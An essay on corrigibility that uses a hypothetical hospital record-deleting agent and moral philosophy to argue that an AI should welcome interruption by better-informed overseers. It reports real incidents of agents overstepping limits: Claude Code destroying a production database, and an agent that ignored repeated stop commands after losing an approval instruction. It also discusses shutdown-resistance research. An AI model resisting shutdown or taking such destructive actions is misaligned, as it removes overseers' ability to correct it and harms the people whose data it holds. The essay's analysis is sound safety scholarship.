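# Why an AI System Should Welcome Interruption by Better-Informed Overseers

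## An AI that knows less than the person who can stop it

In AI safety research, corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down. The usual worry is that a system with almost any goal has a motive to prevent shutdown, because it can achieve very little once it is off. A less noticed problem is that even a system with good goals can be about to do something terrible because it lacks a fact that someone watching it knows.

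For example, a maintenance agent, an AI that looks after a hospital's data storage, is about to delete a batch of medical records listed as duplicates in its logs. On that evidence, the probability that they are duplicates is 0.9. Deleting duplicates is worth +10, deleting the only copies is worth −50, and being stopped is worth 0 because nothing changes. The AI's overseer, a person entitled to watch its actions and able to stop them, has just learned that these are the only copies.

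| | Duplicates (probability 0.9) | Only copies (probability 0.1) | Expected value on the AI's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI deletes | +10 | −50 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = +4 |
| The overseer stops it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So the AI is behaving sensibly given what it knows. Leaving the records alone would be the better choice only if the probability of duplicates fell below 5/6, or about 0.83. The numbers are also based on the assumption that the AI and the overseer value the outcomes the same way. Both want patients to keep their records, and both would like the clutter gone. They differ only about the facts, and the AI doesn't know that the overseer has learned anything.

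A real incident from February 2026 comes close. The engineer Alexey Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, describes letting Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, set up a website with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure by consulting a "state file" of what already exists. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without the file, Terraform treated the account as empty, and the agent started building everything from scratch. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources, knew that the infrastructure was already there, and halted the agent to ask why it was creating so many. At that moment he was the overseer with the missing fact. (The evening got worse, for reasons that come up below.)

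### Agent, victim and bystander

The problem can be described without computers. An agent is about to act, the act would harm people, and a third party knows something the agent does not. Moral philosophers have written many cases with this structure or close to it. Bruno (2025), in *Perspectivism and Rights*, imagines a host about to spoon sugar into a guest's tea when, unknown to both, someone has laced the sugar with an undetectable poison. Graham, in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, describes a woman named Chen who is about to flip a light switch to help a friend look for her wallet, but the switch will set off a bomb and kill twenty people. Adding a bystander who knows about the poison or the bomb would give either case all three parties.

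*Killing Minimally Responsible Threats* (Bazargan, 2014) describes a case in which a serial killer is loose in a small town. His identical twin, whom nobody knows about, knocks at a door to ask for directions. The resident reasonably mistakes the twin for the killer and prepares to shoot. A disinterested third party can intervene just in time.

The deletion case resembles the third of these more than the other two. The host and Chen do not suspect any danger. Bazargan's resident, however justified, can recognise that shooting anyone is morally risky, and the maintenance agent likewise estimates a one-in-ten chance of disaster. But Bazargan's third party can save the twin only by killing the resident, while the overseer merely has to halt a program. The reasons for stopping the AI therefore have far less to outweigh than they would in the self-defence cases, at least if the AI has no serious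 interest of its own in carrying on.

The overseer also has an advantage over someone who can only give advice. Kiesewetter (2011), in *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*, describes several ways a better-informed person can fail to get a fact across to a doctor choosing a treatment: the adviser may be out of earshot, the doctor may mistrust the adviser, or a bystander may decide to keep quiet. In each case, the doctor acts on the information she already has. An overseer with a working stop control can prevent the harm without first convincing the AI.

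### Three readings of one constraint

Suppose the relevant moral constraint is "do not destroy the only record of a patient's care". Whether the AI breaks it depends on whether we judge the act by the facts, by the AI's beliefs or by the available evidence. Derek Parfit distinguished these senses of "wrong" in *On What Matters*, and *Not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, sets out his definitions. An act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, if we knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the *belief-relative* sense if it would be wrong if our beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense if it would be wrong if we believed what the available evidence gives us decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true.

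On the fact-relative reading the deletion plainly breaks the constraint. These are the only copies, and the 0.9 has no bearing on it.

On the belief-relative reading, whether the AI acts wrongly depends only on what it believes. If it believes the records are duplicates, it does nothing wrong, even if it skipped a clear warning in the logs that a backup had failed. This is a strange result, and Kiesewetter likewise objects that, on belief-relative accounts of what one ought to do, an agent could escape a requirement by failing to believe an inconvenient truth for which it has overwhelming evidence.

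The evidence-relative reading closes that loophole, because a skipped warning still counts as evidence. The running example has no such warning, so the deletion seems acceptable under this reading, though two details complicate that conclusion.

The first is the missing tenth. Does a probability of 0.9 give the AI decisive reason to believe that the records are duplicates, or only that they are very probably duplicates? If the latter, the constraint needs some rule about how much risk of destroying an only copy is tolerable, and an expected value of +4 does not supply one. Someone could accept the arithmetic and still think that a one-in-ten gamble with other people's medical histories is too much. (Whether patients have a right against the gamble itself, as well as against the loss, is part of the larger problem of rights under ignorance.)

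The Philosophers' Magazine distinguishes the evidence available from the evidence available *to her*. The distinction matters a great deal here because perhaps a single message would give the AI the decisive fact. If the available evidence includes whatever the overseer could have told the AI, deleting the records is wrong relative to the evidence too. The more natural reading, which also preserves the puzzle, counts only the evidence the AI itself has. On that reading, and assuming the 10 percent risk is acceptable, deleting the records is wrong relative to the facts but permissible relative to the AI's evidence and beliefs.

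Objectivists and perspectivists disagree about which verdict settles what the AI ought to do. *Objectivism* is the view that what an agent ought to do depends on all the facts, whether or not the agent could know them. An objectivist holds that the AI ought not to delete the records, but can add that nobody should blame it for deleting them if its ignorance is blameless. *Perspectivism* is the view that only facts within the agent's reach matter to what it ought to do. A perspectivist who goes by the AI's evidence and accepts the risk holds that the AI may delete the records, even if everyone regrets the result.

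Graham and Kiesewetter come down on opposite sides, but both deny that the dispute is only about words and that each side can keep its own "ought". Graham points out that a conscientious person who asks "what would it be wrong for me to do?" is asking one question and wants one answer. Kiesewetter argues that an agent can consistently believe that it ought to act relative to one body of information and ought not to relative to another, but cannot rationally intend both to act and not to act. The maintenance agent either deletes the files or leaves them. The Philosophers' Magazine tries to replace Parfit's several senses of "wrong" with a single "wrong" judged *given only* certain facts, but decides that "given only" makes no clear sense and finds every option unsatisfactory. The three labels are still useful for sorting verdicts, but sorting them doesn't settle what the AI should do.

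### Two ways of being better informed

"The overseer knows better" can mean that the overseer knows everything relevant that the AI knows, and more. It can also mean that the overseer knows one important thing the AI doesn't, while missing others.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) make the first idea precise in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They call the AI's observations *redundant* when they add no information about the state of the world beyond what the human's observations provide. The human need not have seen what the AI saw. In the running case, the overseer may never have opened the logs, but the payoffs depend only on whether the records are duplicates, and the overseer knows whether they are. Nothing in the logs could improve the decision, so for this one choice the overseer is better informed in the full sense.

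That stops being true if the case changes slightly. Suppose the overseer has learned only that the backup server lost its files overnight, and infers that the main server holds the only remaining copy of the records. But the AI wrote a fresh copy to another server this morning. The overseer knows something true and important that the AI doesn't, and is still wrong about the records. Stopping the AI would now lose +10 with no benefit.

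Garber and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which a person wants some files deleted. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, the AI knows which version the deletion code works on, and whether running the code is a good idea depends on both.

After the first stop, Grigorev told the agent to remove the duplicates it had just created. Meanwhile, he fetched the old Terraform archive from his other computer and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the archive and swapped in the older state file, which described the live infrastructure of a different project, a platform for online courses. It then proposed to clear everything with a single "destroy" command, on the ground that Terraform had created the resources and so should remove them. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let the agent run it. He knew what the old infrastructure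 was, but he had not noticed that the agent had swapped the state file. The command wiped out the platform and its database, including two and a half years of student submissions. Amazon's cloud support needed about a day to restore the data.

The agent had shown better judgment than Grigorev earlier, when it advised him to keep the two projects separate and he overruled it to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month. If a person has the authority to stop an AI and was right to use it an hour ago, that is weak evidence that they have all the information the AI has now.

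### Listening, deferring, tolerating, welcoming

Suppose the overseer writes, "Stop, those are the only copies." An AI that merely *listens* treats the message as evidence and then decides for itself. If the message lowers its probability that duplicates exist from 0.9 to 0.2, it leaves the records alone. If it thinks the overseer is often confused about backups and lowers the probability only to 0.85, deletion still has an expected value of +1, so it goes ahead. An AI that *defers* lets the overseer decide whether to delete the records, so it stops in both cases. Garber and colleagues include deferring as a separate move in their model. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the human to decide.

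Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that Claude Code's users can already require it to ask permission before certain actions, but that some coders prefer to let it run because asking takes time. But an agent can lose such an instruction. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had told an agent called OpenClaw to seek approval before acting on her inbox. The agent lost that instruction when its software condensed the conversation, and it kept trying to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop. In Yue's account, reproduced by Willison (2026), she could not stop it from her phone and ran to the computer that hosted it.

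Deference concerns what an AI does, while *welcoming* interruption concerns what it prefers. An AI that tolerates a stop halts when told to, but it may not care whether the overseer has a working stop control, or may even wish the control were gone. An AI that welcomes interruption prefers that the overseer be able to stop the deletion. *The Veto Variable* (2026) draws the same distinction among research proposals. In the off-switch game, a model in which an AI unsure of its true objective can leave the decision to a human, the AI has a positive incentive to preserve the switch. Other researchers have aimed only for indifference to correction, or for agents with no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time. This last approach has the advantage of not requiring the AI to be uncertain about its objective.

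Suppose the maintenance agent notices that the overseer's stop button has come unplugged. If the agent is indifferent to interruption, it will not have unplugged the button, but it has no reason to mention the problem either. An agent that welcomes interruption does have a reason, because it considers itself worse off without a working button. Accounts of corrigibility differ on whether the agent must do anything about the button. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Nate Soares and colleagues, who first framed the problem, wanted agents that tend to repair broken shutdown buttons. Elliott Thornley's later, narrower formulation requires only that the agent shut down when someone presses the button and that it neither prevent nor cause the pressing, so an indifferent agent could satisfy it and still leave the button unplugged.

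*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) cites a further requirement from Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, that an AI keep a human informed enough to ask for shutdown when shutdown would help. An AI that welcomes interruption has a motive to do this without being asked, for instance by telling the overseer what it is about to delete and how sure it is. Telling the overseer might well cause a shutdown, which Thornley's second condition rules out. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops that part of the condition because encouraging shutdown may not be a bad thing when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe.

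An AI can also be too welcoming of interruption. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a proposal by Vincent Conitzer for an AI whose primary goal is to be switched off. The maintenance agent's goal is instead to remove duplicates, and on its evidence, a stop would interfere with that nine times in ten. It might still have reason to want the overseer to be *able* to stop it, even if it hopes the overseer won't need to.

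### What the AI owes and what it has reason to want

The maintenance agent raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is what it owes to others. Does it wrong the patients if it deletes their records on good but misleading evidence, and does it wrong them or the overseer if it resists, that is, acts to prevent the stop or make it ineffective? The second is what the AI has reason to want given its own aims, apart from any duties. Answering one question may not answer the other. An AI might owe it to the patients to yield while seeing no benefit to its own goals, like an employee who obeys a recall notice but thinks it a waste of time. Or it might have excellent reasons of its own to want an overseer nearby and owe nobody anything.

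In the running case, based on the AI's evidence, a stop that arrived at random would forgo an expected gain of 4. Given what the overseer knows, the same stop prevents a loss of 50, measured on the scale the AI uses to judge its own success.

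## Whether acting on one's own evidence wrongs anyone

Suppose nobody stops the maintenance agent, and it deletes the batch on good but misleading evidence. Some patients lose the only record of their care. Has the agent *wronged* them? To wrong someone is to breach a duty one owes to that particular person, who then has a complaint that other people lack.

An agent that destroys patients' records because it is misinformed seems to wrong those patients. They surely have a right that others not destroy their records, and that right would give them little protection if it disappeared whenever someone was misinformed. But the agent did what its evidence supported, which suggests that it wronged no one. Bruno's poisoned-sugar case, discussed earlier, shows that it is hard to respect both thoughts.

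### Three claims that conflict

Bruno's main example is a diary. Rayan has never allowed her flatmate Sam to read hers. One day her identical twin Riya, whom Sam has never heard of, poses as Rayan, tells him to go ahead and mentions that the diary is in the bedside drawer. Sam has no ground for suspicion. Now consider three claims:

1. Rayan has a right against everyone, including Sam, that they not read her diary without her consent.
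2. If Rayan has this right against Sam, then Sam has an obligation to her not to read it. (Philosophers call this the correlativity of rights and duties.)
3. If Sam has an obligation not to read it, then he has a reason not to read it.

Together they entail that Rayan's lack of consent is a reason for Sam to leave the diary alone. But perspectivists hold that a fact can be a reason for someone only if that person is in a position to know it, and Sam is not in a position to know this one. So a perspectivist has to give up one of the three claims, though each looks obviously true.

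Bruno starts with a stronger version of the third claim, on which an obligation settles what Sam ought to do. That version is easier to reject. If paramedics urgently need Riya's blood group and Sam knows he can find it in the diary, he may read it, because his obligation to help save Riya's life outweighs the obligation he still has to Rayan. But this doesn't help with the impersonation, where Sam has nothing to weigh. The conflict therefore returns with the weaker claim that an obligation gives *some* reason.

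The host with the poisoned sugar is in Sam's position. The guest has a right that nobody poison her, but the host cannot detect the poison, so on a perspectivist view it gives the host no reason to hold back. (Bruno adds that "this is pure sugar" isn't a reason to serve it either, because it's false. The host's reasons have to be true facts, such as the label on the jar and the guest's request.)

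The maintenance agent is in a slightly worse position than Sam or the host. Its own evidence includes a one-in-ten chance that these records are the only copies, and even a perspectivist would count that chance as a reason against deleting them. But the agent would have the same reason if the records were duplicates. It lacks the much weightier reason that comes from the patients' actual situation, so the puzzle about the patients' right remains.

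### Objectivism and the three drugs

The obvious solution is to drop perspectivism. In *What kind of perspectivism?*, Kiesewetter (2018) retells a case from Judith Jarvis Thomson. Billy comes home at nine and flips his hall switch, as he does every evening. Through a series of coincidences nobody could have predicted, this releases a flash of electricity next door and badly burns his neighbour Alice. Thomson holds that Billy was morally obligated not to flip the switch. An objectivist can likewise hold that the AI wronged the patients but has a complete excuse, and can therefore keep all three of Bruno's claims.

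Objectivism also fits the way people talk about someone who knows less than they do. Littlejohn points out in *Critical Notice Living with Uncertainty* that when a better-informed adviser tells a doctor that she ought to give a different drug, the adviser seems to speak truly, even if he knows that she won't listen. An overseer who mutters "it ought not to be deleting those" about an AI system seems to be right in the same way.

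The main argument against objectivism comes from a case by Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot find out which is which. Littlejohn's version of the case values partial relief at +40, a complete cure at +50 and death at −100, so a guess between B and C has an expected value of −25. Jill should obviously give A, but objectivism seems to imply that she ought to give whichever of B and C is the cure.

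Objectivists usually respond that giving A is wrong but that nobody should blame Jill for it. Kiesewetter replies that this leaves Jill without guidance. Unlike Billy, who is mistaken about what he objectively ought to do, Jill knows that she objectively ought not to give A. If she is rational and intends to do what she believes she ought to do, she will have to rule out A and gamble with John's life.

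The same structure appears if the maintenance agent has a third option, moving the records to a slow archive. Suppose archiving frees most of the space but makes the records a little harder to retrieve.

| | Duplicates (0.9) | Only copies (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | +10 | −50 | +4 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Archive | +8 | −1 | +7.1 |

Any sensible administrator would want the agent to archive the records, even though archiving is never the best option given the facts. Deleting them is better if they are duplicates, and leaving them alone is better if they aren't.

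An objectivist can resist in two ways. The first, given in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, is to say that a conscientious person normally avoids what she knows to be wrong because she can normally identify a permissible alternative. Jill can't, so she may knowingly do a minor wrong for fear of doing a terrible one. This is coherent, but as the review notes, it would be odd for Jill to give the harmless drug while thinking "I know this is wrong".

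The other reply seems better. An objectivist can agree that Jill ought to give A, because the facts of a situation include facts about what the agent knows, and some duties depend on those facts. Doctors have a duty not to take reckless chances with their patients' lives. Since Jill can't tell the cure from the poison, giving either would be reckless, even if it happened to work. Kiesewetter accepts that objectivists can say this about particular duties. For instance, a journalist may have a duty to double-check a story only because she doesn't know it is true. But objectivists deny that ignorance limits *every* duty.

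An awkward feature of this reply is that Jill cannot weigh her duty to avoid recklessness against her duty to cure John, because if she knew which drug was the cure, giving it would no longer be reckless. Only someone better informed could weigh them. Still, Jill can see that guessing is reckless without weighing the two duties, so she has the guidance she needs.

*Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance* makes the more ambitious claim that objectivism can never guide action correctly, with or without a third drug. It argues that correct guidance requires agents who can believe things for the right reasons, and that objectivism about action commits one to an objectivism about belief that rules this out. An objectivist can escape the argument by rejecting that commitment.

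If the recklessness reply works, objectivists can answer Jackson's case without changing their view of the original deletion. On that view, the AI was not reckless, assuming that a one-in-ten risk is acceptable. But it breached a separate duty not to destroy the only copies, so the patients have a complaint.

### Rights against risk

A perspectivist could instead give up the first claim, that patients have a right against the destruction of their records whatever anyone knows. Zimmerman (2007), in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, does this with the example of a borrowed book. A borrower has promised to return the book by Friday and must choose between two delivery services. All the evidence favours the first, but it loses the parcel, which the second would have delivered. According to Zimmerman, the lender never had a right to the book's arrival, only a right that the borrower not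 pass up a better prospect of returning it, and the borrower respected that right by choosing the first service.

Zimmerman supports this with a medical case. A doctor hurrying to a patient can take one of three roads. The doctor knows that the first takes 30 minutes. One of the others takes 25 minutes and the other takes two hours, but the doctor doesn't know which is which. Suppose the doctor tosses a coin to choose between those two and happens to arrive in 25 minutes. The patient would still have good reason to be angry on learning about the gamble. If the patient has a complaint even though nothing went wrong, rights must depend at least partly on risk.

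Zimmerman's account still gives the patients in the running example some protection. He allows for obligations that something more important can outweigh. Leaving the records alone gives patients a better prospect of keeping them than deletion does, so the AI has an obligation of this sort to leave them alone, and the patients have a matching right. The value of clearing the storage may outweigh it. But the right is the same whether or not the records are duplicates. It is hard to believe that a patient whose history has vanished has no more of a complaint about the deletion than one whose history is safe on another server.

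Bruno objects that Zimmerman's approach gives people too few rights. Rayan would lose her right against Sam as soon as her twin deceived him, although she did nothing and knew nothing about it. Zimmerman also applies his view to ignorance about morality, which leads to worse results. If ancient Hittite slaveholders could not have realised that slavery was wrong, their slaves had no right to freedom, and a slave who concluded that she had such a right would be mistaken.

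Bruno also thinks the approach gives people rights they shouldn't have. Suppose Fang falls seriously ill on holiday and tries to tell a doctor that she has a fatal allergy to penicillin. They don't share a language, and the doctor reasonably takes her distress as a plea for urgent treatment. Fang has a right to good treatment, and on the doctor's evidence good treatment means penicillin. So she apparently has a right that the doctor give her the drug that will kill her. Similarly, the hospital would have a right that the AI delete the only copies of its records, even though it would strongly object if it knew the facts.

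In Zimmerman's later work, only the justified beliefs an agent has actually formed count. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of someone who borrows a book and then forgets about it. On this view, the owner's right to have it back may depend on what the borrower remembers. AI agents forget things in the same way, as Summer Yue's agent forgot her instruction to ask first. It would be strange if a technical limit on an agent's memory could cancel somebody's rights.

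Littlejohn also considers what we owe people after harming them. He imagines that Mustard serves his new neighbour Plum mushrooms that he has good reason to think are safe, but that turn out to be poisonous. Another neighbour, White, is equally ill from something unrelated, and Mustard has enough antidote for only one of them. It seems that he owes it to Plum first, which is hard to explain if he did nothing that even counted against her rights.

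Zimmerman can explain some duties after a loss. When the borrower learns that the parcel never arrived, the lender's continuing interest in the book creates a fresh obligation to find or replace it. A hospital that discovers a deletion could likewise have to try to recover the records. But this doesn't explain why Mustard owes more to Plum than to White. In the book that Littlejohn reviews, Zimmerman answers that White may be just as deserving as Plum, and Mustard just as innocent as she is. Littlejohn replies that White would be just as deserving if Mustard had poisoned Plum on purpose, and nobody would then deny that Mustard owed more to Plum.

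### Infringement without violation

Bruno keeps the right and gives up the third claim. On his view, an obligation normally gives its bearer a reason to comply, but not when the bearer has no access to the facts behind it. Sam therefore has an obligation not to read the diary but no reason not to, and he acts permissibly when he reads it. He *infringes* Rayan's right (acts against it permissibly) rather than *violating* it (acting against it impermissibly).

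Philosophers already use this distinction for emergencies. In Joel Feinberg's well-known example, a freezing hiker breaks into a locked cabin to survive. He does nothing wrong but owes the owner an explanation and probably compensation. Bruno extends the idea to innocent mistakes. Suppose pranksters have swapped the signs and someone breaks into your cabin, justifiably believing it is the one he has just bought. He too owes you an explanation and probably payment for the door. The simplest reason is that the cabin was yours, since he would owe you nothing if you had sold it the week before.

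These duties depend on evidence as well, so they begin only when the person finds out what happened. That may sound feeble, but the victim can bring it about by pointing out the mistake. (Bruno thinks that a right-holder's power to demand compliance survives the other party's ignorance too, which becomes important once someone tries to interrupt the AI.)

On this account, the AI infringed the right of every patient whose only record it deleted, but did so permissibly if the one-in-ten risk was acceptable. Once the loss is discovered, those patients are entitled to an explanation and to whatever recovery or compensation is possible. A patient whose record survives elsewhere has no such claim.

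Bruno also accepts rights against risk, alongside the right against the harm itself. Taking an unjustified chance with someone's records shows disregard for that person even if nothing is lost, and it calls for a sincere apology, while compensation is for actual damage. Zimmerman rejects this pairing because he thinks the two rights would constantly create dilemmas, for instance when the evidence counts against the only delivery service that would actually work. Bruno's view avoids these dilemmas because the borrower in that case has no reason to use the unpromising service, and so faces no conflict in using the other one.

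This view implies that an obligation can exist without giving any reason at all to comply with it, and Bruno admits that this departs substantially from how people think about rights. He considers softening the departure by distinguishing the reasons that exist from the reasons an agent *has*. There is a decisive reason for the AI not to delete the records, which the overseer knows but the AI doesn't have. Bruno warns against expecting too much from the distinction, since the reasons the AI has still determine what it ought to do.

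Even so, Bruno's account handles the deletion better than Zimmerman's, because it makes the actual loss part of the complaint. Bruno's account and the objectivist's are closer in merit. They disagree about whether the AI should have acted differently, but both would give much the same answer to a patient who asked what happened to her file.

### Whose complaint it is

On all of these views, the patients are the ones with a complaint. The duty protects their interest in their records, and it is owed to them, not to whoever knows that the records are in danger. The overseer has not yet given an instruction that the AI could disobey. The overseer may be horrified, and may be the only person who can speak up for the patients, but this doesn't make the overseer the victim. Even if only the overseer learned the truth, the patients would still be the ones owed an explanation.

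This also means that an overseer who doesn't mind the deletion, or who considers the old files a nuisance, has not thereby excused it on the patients' behalf or waived their rights.

### Whether an AI can wrong anyone

All of this assumes that the maintenance agent can owe people duties. If it can't, correlativity implies that patients have no rights against it, and the agent no more wrongs them through the deletion than a lightning strike on the server would.

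One might argue that it takes little to infringe a right. Bruno suggests that someone who walks into your house under an irresistible post-hypnotic suggestion arguably infringes your rights. Thomson goes further, holding that a person who is falling towards someone else and will crush them would violate the victim's right to life despite not acting at all. The maintenance agent has far more control than the falling person, since it reads logs and would leave the records alone if it learned the truth.

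But the hypnotised intruder and the falling person are people, who owe duties to others the rest of the time. A falling boulder could do the same damage without infringing anyone's rights. At most, then, these cases suggest that something capable of bearing duties can infringe a right while it has no control. They don't show whether software can bear duties, and Bruno leaves open whether we should accept the verdicts about people.

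A more promising argument is that duties are supposed to guide conduct, so perhaps anything that can respond to the relevant reasons can bear them. An agent that cancels a deletion because it finds a record of a failed backup looks like a candidate, but it is hard to establish that it is responding to that reason. If it would also have cancelled after reading that the backup had succeeded, because the word "backup" makes it cautious, it isn't tracking what matters to the patients. Tests can detect this sort of failure, and an agent that passed many of them would have a better claim to be following a duty. A sceptic could still insist that bearing duties also requires consciousness, or an ability to care about the people concerned, and these tests wouldn't settle that.

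The aftermath of the deletion makes the maintenance agent look like a poor candidate for owing anyone amends. It may be able to report what it did and help with the recovery, but it owns nothing to compensate anyone with. It can apologize instantly, which is part of the reason a patient might not value the apology. It may not remember the deletion in its next session. These limits don't settle whether it owes anything, because a penniless person who breaks a window still owes for it. But a penniless person can usually feel obliged to repay the debt and might do so one day, and it's not clear that either is true of the agent.

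So it would be rash to rely heavily on the claim that the AI itself wrongs the patients. Even if only humans and their institutions bear duties, the patients may have a complaint against the company that developed the agent or the hospital that deployed it. The relevant choice is then the decision to let an agent delete records whenever its evidence makes deletion look worthwhile, and the hospital knows more about that policy than the agent knows about any one batch. The hospital cannot claim that a loss was unforeseeable, because if the agent deletes 20 batches, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of being the only copies, the probability of destroying at least one set of only copies is about 88 percent.

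Even someone who rejects Zimmerman's account as a complete theory of rights can use it to ask whether another arrangement, such as a slow archive or a rule that a person must confirm permanent deletions, would have offered patients a better prospect without an unreasonable burden. Zimmerman also notes that people can have obligations about what evidence is available to them. The hospital may have had a duty to make sure that news of a failed backup reached the agent. The developer may never have heard of this hospital, but it can foresee that customers will give the agent permission to delete things.

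Treating the AI as the hospital's tool also changes whose ignorance matters. If the hospital is deleting the records, its responsibility depends on what it could have known, and in the running case its own overseer has just learned that these are the only copies. The agent's misleading logs then excuse the hospital much less. If the overseer had time to pass this on or press the button, the hospital may have violated the patients' rights through an agent that did nothing unreasonable.

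## Whether a better-informed overseer may stop the AI, and whether it may resist

Suppose the overseer sees the deletion coming and presses the stop button. Suppose also that the AI learns nothing from the stop, so the deletion still looks worthwhile to it. Whether a stop should change the AI's mind is a separate question. May the overseer still stop it? And if the AI ignores the signal, or rushes to finish before the signal arrives, whom does it wrong?

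A hospital may switch off its own software whenever it likes, but ownership doesn't explain why it would be right to stop the AI if someone else owned it, or why the AI would be wrong to resist. It helps to ask both questions about a person first.

### The mistaken resident

In a case that Michael Otsuka devised and Bazargan developed, a resident is about to shoot a serial killer's innocent twin. She has good evidence that her life is in danger. Suppose a third party knows that the man is the twin and can save him only by killing her.

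The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) distinguishes two ways to justify this. On a *lesser-evil* justification, the resident keeps her right not to be killed, but something much more important outweighs it, as when someone diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. Killing one person to save one does not obviously meet that standard. On a *liability* justification, she has lost the right through what she is doing. We may owe compensation to someone we harm as the lesser evil, and some philosophers think that person may even fight back, whereas someone who is liable has no complaint, no claim to compensation and no permission to resist.

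Philosophers disagree about what makes a person liable, and their accounts give different verdicts.

| Account | What makes someone liable to defensive harm | The resident | The maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Being to blame for an unjust threat | Not liable | Not liable |
| Causal | Being about to violate someone's right, even without acting | Liable | Liable, if it can violate rights |
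| Responsibility | Being morally responsible for an unjust threat, with or without blame | Liable | Liable, if it can be morally responsible |
| Moral status | Being responsible, and treating the victim as if he lacked a right he has | Liable | Doubtful |

The culpability account, which Kimberly Ferzan defends, is attractive because it implies that nobody loses rights by acting well. But it also implies that the twin may not shoot the resident to save his own life unless he has some other justification, which seems too restrictive. Thomson's causal account seems too permissive. It covers even the falling person in her example, and critics say that it must then cover falling stones.

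Otsuka's version of the responsibility account requires a person to be of sound mind, in control of her actions and aware that what she is doing is dangerous. The resident meets all three conditions, but someone who makes a call on a phone that a terrorist has secretly wired to a bomb is unaware of the danger. If an agent can be morally responsible at all, one that has just estimated a one-in-ten chance of destroying somebody's only record is much more like the resident than the caller.

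Jonathan Quong's moral status account fits the resident because her shot would be permissible only if the visitor had lost his right to life, and he hasn't. The maintenance agent, by contrast, wrongly believes that nobody's only record is at stake, not that patients lack rights over their records. David Clark objects to Quong that a mistake about whether one's action endangers anybody can also make one liable. The deletion case supports Clark, since it would be odd if the AI had a claim against being stopped just because its mistake was about backups rather than patients' rights.

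The responsibility account rests on an idea about fairness. The resident risked someone else's life to protect her own, so if the risk turns out badly, she should bear the harm rather than the twin. McMahan argues in *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners* that if liability is about who should in justice bear a harm that somebody has to bear, a liable person can have no right to fight off the people who justifiably impose it.

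The fairness argument fits the AI awkwardly, because the AI gains nothing for itself from the gamble. The benefit goes to the hospital, which wanted the storage space and set the AI to work. But the hospital is also the one left with cluttered storage if the AI is stopped, so the argument may give the right answer even if the AI isn't the kind of thing that can be liable.

Ferzan and David Rodin think it unfair to hold someone liable who has done everything morality asked of her. The objection is stronger when her evidence suggests that she has a *duty* to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variation in which the visitor's twin is notorious for killing children and the resident has a child to protect, and there it hardly seems right to say that the resident chose to gamble.

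Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, replies that people can already be liable for the costs of permissible acts. In his version of the cabin case, an injured walker breaks in for bandages. The owner would have had no right to keep the walker out, so one might object that paying afterwards is different from being stopped beforehand. But the owner lacks that right because the walker could die if kept out, while the owner would lose only some bandages and a pane of glass. There is no comparable reason against stopping the resident, whose shot would achieve no good at all, or against stopping the deletion of the only copies.

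Even if the resident is liable to some harm, that harm may not be death. On what Bazargan calls the simple account, anyone who is more responsible than her victim for a lethal threat is liable to be killed if nothing milder will stop her. He prefers a complex account, on which liability shrinks with responsibility, and illustrates it with made-up numbers. Suppose someone is 5 percent responsible for a threat to another person's life, and full culpability would multiply the harm to which she is liable by ten. She is then liable to a harm half as bad as death. If she and her victim each have 60 years left, her liability covers the loss of 30 of her years, and taking the other 30 needs a lesser-evil justification. If such a justification requires saving ten times what one takes, killing her would have to save 300 years of life, but her victim has only 60 left.

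Bazargan gives less weight to the harm the resident suffers because he considers her partly responsible for the predicament and her victim not responsible at all. He concludes that the third party may kill the resident, though this infringes a right she still has.

The argument so far is meant to justify killing, and milder measures are much easier to justify. Bazargan says that if a painful pinch would stop the resident, she is liable to a pinch and nothing worse. Pausing a program is probably an even milder measure than that.

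### Liability by the facts or by the evidence

On the accounts discussed so far, a person is liable to defensive harm only if the threat she poses really is unjust. Bas van der Vossen defends an evidence-relative alternative, on which she is liable if and only if she acts in a way that gives her supposed victim sufficient evidence to believe that she poses a threat of unjust harm, whether or not she does. He argues for this by comparing Jackson's three-drug case with one in which someone kills an apparent murderer. Critics reply that the argument fails and that liability depends on the facts, although permissibility may sometimes depend on the evidence.

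The identical twin is a problem for the evidence-relative view. Because he looks like his brother, he gives the resident strong evidence that he is a killer merely by knocking at the door. If that counts as acting in a way that supplies the evidence, he is liable to be shot and has no complaint. This is hard to accept, since he only wanted directions. The view does better with a prankster who points a realistic toy gun at someone and threatens to shoot, but the prankster, unlike the twin, is to blame for the misleading appearance.

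In the maintenance agent case, the two views agree as long as the overseer is right. They disagree in the variation where the AI has already saved a fresh copy on another server and the overseer doesn't know it. If van der Vossen's view extends to people who defend others, the AI is liable to be stopped because the overseer has good evidence of a threat. On the factual view, the AI isn't liable, because it threatens nobody.

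The critics' combination seems better here. The overseer may stop the AI on good evidence, and we needn't pretend that the AI has forfeited anything by doing useful work. (It may never have had a right against being paused in the first place, in which case there was nothing to forfeit.)

### Whether both sides can be in the right

Heidi Hurd, a philosopher of law, argued in a 1999 book that whether others may prevent an act depends on whether the act is justified. Under this *correspondence thesis*, the AI can't be justified in deleting the records if the overseer is justified in stopping it.

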